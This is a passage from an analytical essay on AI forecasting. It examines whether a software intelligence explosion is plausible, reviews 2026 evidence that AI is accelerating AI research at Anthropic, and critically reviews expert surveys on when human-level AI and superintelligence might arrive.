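When *r* is above 1, the intervals shrink fast enough that infinitely many of them fit into a finite time. No real program can improve forever, so *r* would eventually have to fall below 1, ending the explosion. How much happens before then depends on how much better software can get.

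*How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, gives a fuller model of this kind, in which *r* falls as software approaches its limits. They put the starting value of *r* between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2, a range that allows for either an explosion or slowing progress. They thought it likely that more than three years of ordinary AI progress would happen in less than one year, and gave about a 20% chance that more than ten years of progress would. The starting speed matters as much as *r* does. At *r* = 1.2, if the first doubling took one month instead of twelve, the total time would fall from nine years to about nine months.

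A common objection is that ideas get harder to find. The model already allows for this, since in every row of the table each doubling takes more work than the last. The outcome depends on whether the AI improves faster than the problems get harder.

Limited computing power is a more serious difficulty, because AI researchers need chips to test their ideas. Ajeya Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) uses a standard formula from economics in which research labour and computing for experiments matter equally, so doubling the labour alone speeds up research by only 41%. Progress in the *r* = 2 row of the table would then stop accelerating, with every doubling taking 12 months. The usual reply is that better software also lets the same chips run more experiments. That works if small experiments are a good guide to what happens in large models, but chips remain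 a bottleneck if researchers have to test their ideas at full scale.

Muehlhauser's point about slow experiments is weaker here than it was for physics, because an experiment on software can run entirely inside a computer. But people may slow the research more than the chips do. Narayanan expects AI to take over any task that can be specified clearly, leaving people with the essential work between those tasks that is hard to write down.

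### What AI has done to the pace of research

In September 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The company based this estimate on ratings by its own models. Narayanan noted that the highest level of automation on Anthropic's chart was still at 0%. He also argued that handing tasks to AI is different from making faster progress. Many software teams now have AI write nearly all their code, but he thinks they release software only moderately faster, with unclear benefits for users.

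Anthropic's engineers each contributed eight times as many lines of code in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Anthropic also regularly tests how much faster each new model can make some training code run. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude now writes more than 80 percent of its merged code*, the speed-up rose from about threefold in May 2025 to about 52-fold in April 2026. That improvement on one well-defined task is no reason to expect a similar speed-up in research as a whole.

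METR, which evaluates AI systems, tried to measure the pace of research directly. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August to October 2026, with the equivalent of two and a half people working full time. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes about fifteen interviews and a review of internal data on test scores, computing, headcount and the use of AI. METR, which took no payment, concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't have surprised METR.

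The central measurement is an index that combines many tests. Anthropic's scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, though other reasonable analyses of the data give anything from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that including unreleased models raises the estimate. From the public models alone, a reader could see a single jump when Anthropic released its Mythos model and no lasting change of pace.

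METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain it. Outsiders can't check the 80% figure. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the details could help competitors. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The overall doubling is therefore better supported than the share credited to AI.

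Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the study and didn't see the redacted evidence, estimated how much more productive AI must make each researcher to double the pace of progress. Some progress comes from using more computing for training, so algorithms would have to improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Experiments also need chips, so labour would have to become four to nine times as productive. The easiest ideas are also running out faster than before, and her final estimate is about ten times, with a lot of uncertainty. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve times.

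If Cotra is right, AI has already made researchers ten times as productive, but this has only doubled the pace of progress. She writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

The futurist Ramez Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, thinks the loop is much too weak for that. He estimates that it would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself, which roughly corresponds to *r* = 1 in the table. He argues that keeping up the present pace already takes exponentially more resources, and that better AI may be needed just to stop progress from slowing down. He also wrote in September that there were no signs of acceleration, but METR's November report is strong evidence against that claim. His main argument still holds, because AI can double the pace of research and yet be far too weak to keep accelerating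 it.

One year of faster progress can't settle whether *r* is above 1, because a feedback loop that will keep accelerating and one that will soon fade can both begin by doubling the pace. Even continued acceleration wouldn't settle it by itself, since Anthropic also keeps adding chips. Noah Smith, the economics blogger who published Naam's essay, is agnostic about the explosion but expects the AI of 2040 to look godlike either way. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026), he doubts that discussions of AI safety should center on the explosion. Urban's ASI could arrive without one, but then people would have years to see it coming.

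## Evidence from surveys: when experts expected human-level AI

Urban gives only one expert forecast in part one. He writes that a survey asked hundreds of scientists when AGI would more likely than not exist, and that the median answer was 2040. Müller and Bostrom (2016) describe this survey, conducted in 2012–13, in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. Bostrom ran it partly for his book *Superintelligence*.

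### Where 2040 came from

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Bostrom sent a questionnaire to four groups: attendees of a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI that Müller organised, attendees of two AGI conferences in Oxford in December 2012, members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, and the 100 most-cited living authors in AI. Urban's "hundreds" fits the roughly 550 people who received the questionnaire better than the 170 who answered.

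Müller and Bostrom asked about "high-level machine intelligence", which can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". They avoided the term AGI because they didn't want people to link the survey with a particular camp. Respondents had to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and then give the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% probability that such a machine would exist. They were also asked how likely it was that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years of the first such machine, and within thirty. The table gives the median answers.

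| Group | Answered | 10% | 50% | 90% | Superintelligence within 2 years | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 | 10% | 60% |
| AGI conferences | 72 of 111 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 | 15% | 90% |
| Greek association | 26 of 250 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 | 5% | 55% |
| Most-cited authors | 29 of 100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 | 5% | 50% |
| Everyone | 170 of 549 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 | 10% | 75% |

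Urban treats the machine in Müller and Bostrom's survey question as an AGI, but the definitions differ. Urban's AGI can do any intellectual task a human can, while the survey's machine has to match a typical person in most professions. The survey's standard is easier to meet because it doesn't cover every task, but harder because many professions involve physical work. Müller and Bostrom later admitted that they should perhaps have explained what "most" meant.

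The combined median of 2040 is also the median of the AGI group, which supplied 42% of the answers. The other three groups had medians of 2048 or 2050. Muehlhauser told Urban's readers to use the median of 2050 from the most-cited authors, because the combined figure included surveys of people who were mostly not AI scientists. He was right to prefer the most-cited authors, but his reason really applies only to the philosophy conference. Most people in the AGI group did technical work, and 107 of the 170 total answers came from people whose main discipline was computer science.

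Enthusiasm probably distorted the figure more than ignorance did. AI Impacts points out in *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015) that people who expect AGI soon are more likely to choose to work on it, and that people generally underestimate how long their own projects will take. The AGI group also had unusual views. When Müller and Bostrom asked which lines of research would contribute most to human-level AI, 46% of that group included whole brain emulation in their answer, while none of the most-cited authors did.

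As Muehlhauser said, ten years isn't a big difference, and the most-cited authors gave an earlier 90% date than the group as a whole. But there were only 29 of them, and people who thought the question silly may not have replied. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a well-known critic of AI, refused to answer and called the questionnaire biased and "a waste of time". To find out whether other non-respondents agreed with him, Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 of them by personal email. Three replied, and their answers didn't lean towards later dates, but three are too few to show what the rest thought.

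The medians also leave out everyone who answered "never". Only seven people gave that answer to the 50% question, too few to matter much, but 28 gave it to the 90% question. Counting them as later than any date would make the 90% median later than 2075. Urban tells teenage readers that over half of the experts were almost certain AGI would arrive in their lifetime, and that claim depends on leaving these 28 out.

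### From 2040 to 2060

In part two of his Wait But Why post, Urban adds a poll that the film-maker James Barrat conducted with the AGI researcher Ben Goertzel. In it, 42% of respondents expected AGI by 2030, another 25% by 2050, 20% by 2100 and 10% after 2100, while 2% said never. Urban considers these results pretty similar to the first survey's and is struck by how few people said never.

He shouldn't have been surprised, because the respondents had all attended Goertzel's annual conference on AGI. *AGI-11 survey*, Mills's summary for AI Impacts, reports that 60 of the more than 200 people registered answered, so the 2% was one person. They replied by email after the 2011 conference, and each could define AGI however they liked. The agreement between the two polls adds little evidence, since the largest group in Müller and Bostrom's survey came from a later conference in the same series.

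Urban then estimates when ASI will arrive. The median respondent in Müller and Bostrom's survey gave a 10% chance of ASI within two years of human-level AI and a 75% chance within 30. Urban guesses that the same person would have given a 50% chance within 20 years. This is reasonable, because a straight line between the two answers reaches 50% at about 19 years. He adds 20 years to 2040 and calls 2060 the median expert's most realistic guess.

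Two medians don't generally add up to the median of the total, though. Suppose the wait for AGI and the wait from AGI to ASI are each equally likely to last 10, 20 or 60 years, independently of each other. Each has a median of 20 years, so Urban's method gives 40. But the nine equally likely combinations total 20, 30, 30, 40, 70, 70, 80, 80 and 120 years, and the middle one is 70. The total is long if either wait is long, which is more likely than a particular one of them being long. The medians would add up if a long first wait always came with a long second one, but nobody asked the experts about that. Some of the experts did expect very long delays, which pulled the mean date for even odds of AGI to 2081, four decades after the median. If Urban's 20 years is right, 2060 is probably too early an estimate for ASI.

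The choice of experts matters even more for superintelligence than it did for AGI. The most-cited authors gave a 50% chance that superintelligence would arrive within thirty years of AGI, so there is no need to guess their median wait. Urban's method, which adds the wait to the AGI date, gives 2050 plus 30, or 2080.

None of these groups thought a very fast transition likely, though some respondents gave it high odds, which is why the mean probability for a transition within two years was 19% while the median was 10%. In part one, as Gizmodo republished it, Urban mentions 2040 in the same sentence as the claim that many thinkers in the field expect the step from AGI to ASI to happen very quickly, then tells the story of the ninety-minute leap. He reported the survey's finding on the date of AGI in part one, but did not report its finding on the speed of the next step until part two, five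 days later.

### Surveys since 2015

AI Impacts has since surveyed much larger groups, all researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. It asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, a harder target than Müller and Bostrom's. The median date for a 50% chance was 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2047 a year later. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) had 2,778 respondents and kept almost all the earlier questions, so new wording can't explain the 13-year drop. AI Impacts had invited researchers from more conferences, which may explain some of it, but ChatGPT had also come out between the two surveys.

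The wording of the question changed the same researchers' answers by about 69 years, more than five times the change that followed ChatGPT. When AI Impacts asked about the full automation of every occupation, instead of every task, the median date in 2023 was 2116. The gap makes little sense, because occupations consist of tasks, and a machine that does every task better than people could do every job. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, cites the gap as a reason for caution about expert surveys.

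The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of AI scientists, economists, people from industry and "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting world events. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's answers from April and May. It defines AGI as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median date for AGI was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

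The panellists gave these dates on the assumption that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system existed. They had first estimated the chance of that, and the median was 80%. Multiplying the two answers gives only about a 40% chance by 2050, and even odds in the late 2050s. (This combines medians as Urban did, so it is equally rough.) The experts of 2026 were considering a machine that beats nine out of ten professionals, whereas Müller and Bostrom had asked about one that matches a typical worker, so the 2026 answers don't necessarily show more pessimism than those of 2013.

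### The laboratory leaders

People who run AI companies give much earlier dates. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, put the chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028 at 50%, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* that Hassabis, who leads the company, said in October 2026 that AGI was two to three years away, down from three to five earlier in the year.

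Much of the gap between Legg's forecast and the panel's comes from different definitions of AGI. His minimal AGI only has to handle the cognitive tasks that most people typically perform, a much lower bar than matching a 90th-percentile lawyer, engineer and accountant in one system. He expects "full AGI", which would cover the whole range of human thought, including developing new scientific theories and composing symphonies, three to six years later, in the early 2030s.

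Full AGI and Hassabis's AGI are both at least as intellectually demanding as the panel's version. Hassabis means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, and he has proposed testing for it by training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity. The panel adds requirements about cost, commercial availability and agreement among experts, which could easily delay its date by a few years but can hardly account for the remaining gap of fifteen years or more. Even assuming that its version of AGI arrives this century, the panel gave it only a 25% chance of arriving by 2039, so there is a real disagreement about how fast AI will improve.

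In September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that AGI had arrived with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought "we're there". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither specified a definition or a test.

Laboratory leaders see unreleased models before anyone else, but they also raise money on the promise of future progress. Their recent forecasts have still been good. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had predicted much slower progress than occurred, AI experts somewhat slower, and company leaders slightly faster. The result supports Todd's 2025 argument that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, which may have biased him, though he also marks several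 of his own forecasts as too slow.

### How much the dates are worth

The experts' worst miss was in mathematics. In December 2024, AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 researchers, and their median date for AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the seven, the problem on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel did better, with its median expert giving a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to, by 2040 (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025).

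But these misses don't show that AGI will also come earlier than forecast. Todd adds that most forecasters expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now, and they were right. The panel defines AGI in terms of doing people's jobs, so this correct forecast may be as relevant as the wrong ones about mathematics. Experts have also expected human-level AI too soon. In 1972 the AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists. According to AI Impacts, a little under a third expected human-level AI by 1992 and almost another third by 2022.

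A median also hides how much experts disagree. Scott Alexander pointed out on his blog, Slate Star Codex, that some AI researchers were practically certain of human-level AI by 2035, while others gave it a 20% chance or less by 2100. Combining such answers requires judgement at each step. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that AI Impacts' respondents give only a few pairs of years and probabilities, so analysts have to fit a curve to each person's answers and then merge the curves.

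Müller and Bostrom wrote that they wanted to gauge perceptions, not to obtain well-founded predictions. Their survey is good evidence that in 2013 many people who knew the field took seriously the idea of AGI within a few decades, which most of Urban's readers hadn't known. It is much weaker evidence about when AGI would arrive.

The median respondent gave AGI only a 10% chance of arriving by 2022, so its absence that year doesn't make the forecast a failure. The 170 answers also can't be treated as 170 separate tests, because they all concern the same event. A sceptic who had given AGI by 2022 a 1% chance would have assigned 99% to what actually happened, compared with the median respondent's 90%, so the outcome barely favours the sceptic. It should still have lowered the respondent's forecast for 2040 from 50% to about 44%, because removing the 10% chance of AGI by 2022 leaves 40 points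 out of 90. AGI in 2030 wouldn't refute the median date of 2040 either, since a straight line between the survey's forecasts for 2022 and 2040 gives it a chance of more than one in four by 2030.
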